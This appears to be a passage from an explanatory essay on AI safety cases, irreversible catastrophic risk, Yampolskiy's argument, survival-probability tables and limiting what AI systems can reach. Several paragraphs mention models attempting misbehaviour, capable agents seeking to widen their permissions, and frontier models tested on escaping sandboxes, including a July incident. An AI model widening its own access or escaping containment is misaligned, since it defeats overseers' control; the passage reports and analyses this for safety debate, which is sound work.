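The best-known criticism of safety cases followed the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and broke up, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found the document full of errors and blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson has made the same objection and wants engineers to look for ways in which a system could be unsafe. OpenAI's dissent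 report is a reasonable answer to this objection, but the dissenter and the people with vetoes all work for the company that wants to train the model.

A second criticism is that a safety case covers only the dangers its writers thought of. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), the blogger thezvi welcomes OpenAI's list but worries about relying on enumerated risks. He doubts that completing the list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would also count a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. That seems right, since an attempt is evidence against any argument that relies on the model being trustworthy.

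General-purpose models are also harder to make a safety case for, because a safety case covers a stated use. An oil platform has one job in one place, but a developer who trains a model for thousands of tasks has to argue about uses nobody has listed and abilities the model does not have when training starts. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) nevertheless holds that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough. This is a modest demand, but even a weak explanation gives outsiders something to criticize.

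### When nobody can repair the damage

Fines, updates and compensation all assume that people survive a failure and can learn from it. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that this assumption breaks down for AI far more capable than people. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016), which he wrote with a co-author, reasons roughly as follows:

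1. Every security system eventually fails.
2. Society can usually tolerate this because it recovers. A bank replaces the stolen card and refunds the customer.
3. A single failure of a superintelligent system could be a catastrophe from which nobody recovers.
4. Such a system must therefore never fail, and nobody can achieve that.

Yampolskiy has since argued that people should not build superintelligence at all. Others accept part of his reasoning. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before resigning, argues that fixing problems as they appear will not work for autonomous AI, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wants AI companies to be run more like nuclear power stations. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes whether the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable"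 among its criteria for deciding which dangers to prepare for in advance.

If the chance of an irreversible disaster is 1% every year, the chance of avoiding one for a century is about 37%. This is the same as the chance that the agent with a 1% chance of error at each step completes 100 steps without an error. Nobody has measured the yearly risk of such a disaster, so the 1% is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on how the risk changes over time.

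| Yearly chance of disaster | Chance of getting through 100 years |
|---|---|
| 1% every year | 37% |
| 0.1% every year | 90% |
| 1% for 50 years, then 2% | 22% |
| 1% for ten years, then half as much in each later decade | 82% |
| Either 0% or 2% every year, with even odds of each | 57% |

With any constant risk above zero, disaster becomes almost certain if one waits long enough. In the fourth row, however, the chance of survival stays close to 82% forever, because the later risks shrink so quickly that they add up to very little. The last row starts with an average risk of 1%, like the first, but gives a much better result because in half the cases there was never any danger.

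A sound reply to the claim that failure is only a matter of time is that the failure rate need not be constant. But engineers usually reduce accident rates by studying accidents, and they cannot study one that nobody survives. They would have to learn from smaller failures and near misses, such as the Hugging Face break-in, and improve their safeguards faster than the models become more dangerous. Anyone who relies on this reply has to show that the total future risk is small, and a fall in last year's incidents is not enough evidence.

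**Harm depends on what a system can reach.** The first step of Yampolskiy's argument covers failures of any kind, while the third covers only catastrophic ones. An attacker who takes complete control of the bank's assistant still gets at most £2,000. Thezvi quotes Sean Heelan, who says that OpenAI should train its models only if it can guarantee that they will not interfere with other people's systems. Thezvi would accept some interference if the damage stayed well within what the company could pay for, but not if it might be unbounded.

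This reply is strong for systems with narrow permissions. It is weaker for a capable agent that looks for ways to widen them, since the limits then have to hold against the agent itself. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to escape, but it says the July incident showed why a sandbox alone is not enough. Those who rely on limiting a system's reach have to show that the limits hold under such attacks and that users will not later remove them to make the product more useful. Yampolskiy's side has to explain believably how a failure would lead to irreversible harm, because showing that a flaw exists does not explain this.

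None of the standards and laws described above demands perfection, but they become stricter as the possible harm grows, from SIL 1 to SIL 4 and from level D to level A. They therefore offer no support for treating an irreversible catastrophe as if it were a burst boiler. If the risk of such a catastrophe were constant, a 99% chance of avoiding it for a century would require a yearly risk of no more than about 1 in 10,000. The British regulator treats the same figure as the highest tolerable risk when only one member of the public could die.

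The demand for zero risk also has a problem. If the harm counts as infinite, then under ALARP no precaution is ever too expensive, however unlikely the disaster. The same reasoning would forbid any research with even a one in a trillion chance of ending civilisation, including research that might prevent another disaster. Yampolskiy's side therefore needs to show not just that the risk is above zero, but that it is large enough to outweigh what people would lose by not building the system.

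Developers have to propose a limit on the risk and provide evidence that they can keep to it. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI's leaders proposed that the industry limit how far AI may surpass human abilities until developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. OpenAI's leaders suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to set common benchmarks. Perplexity may help show how capable a model is, but the companies would still have to agree on how much undetected misbehaviour is too much.
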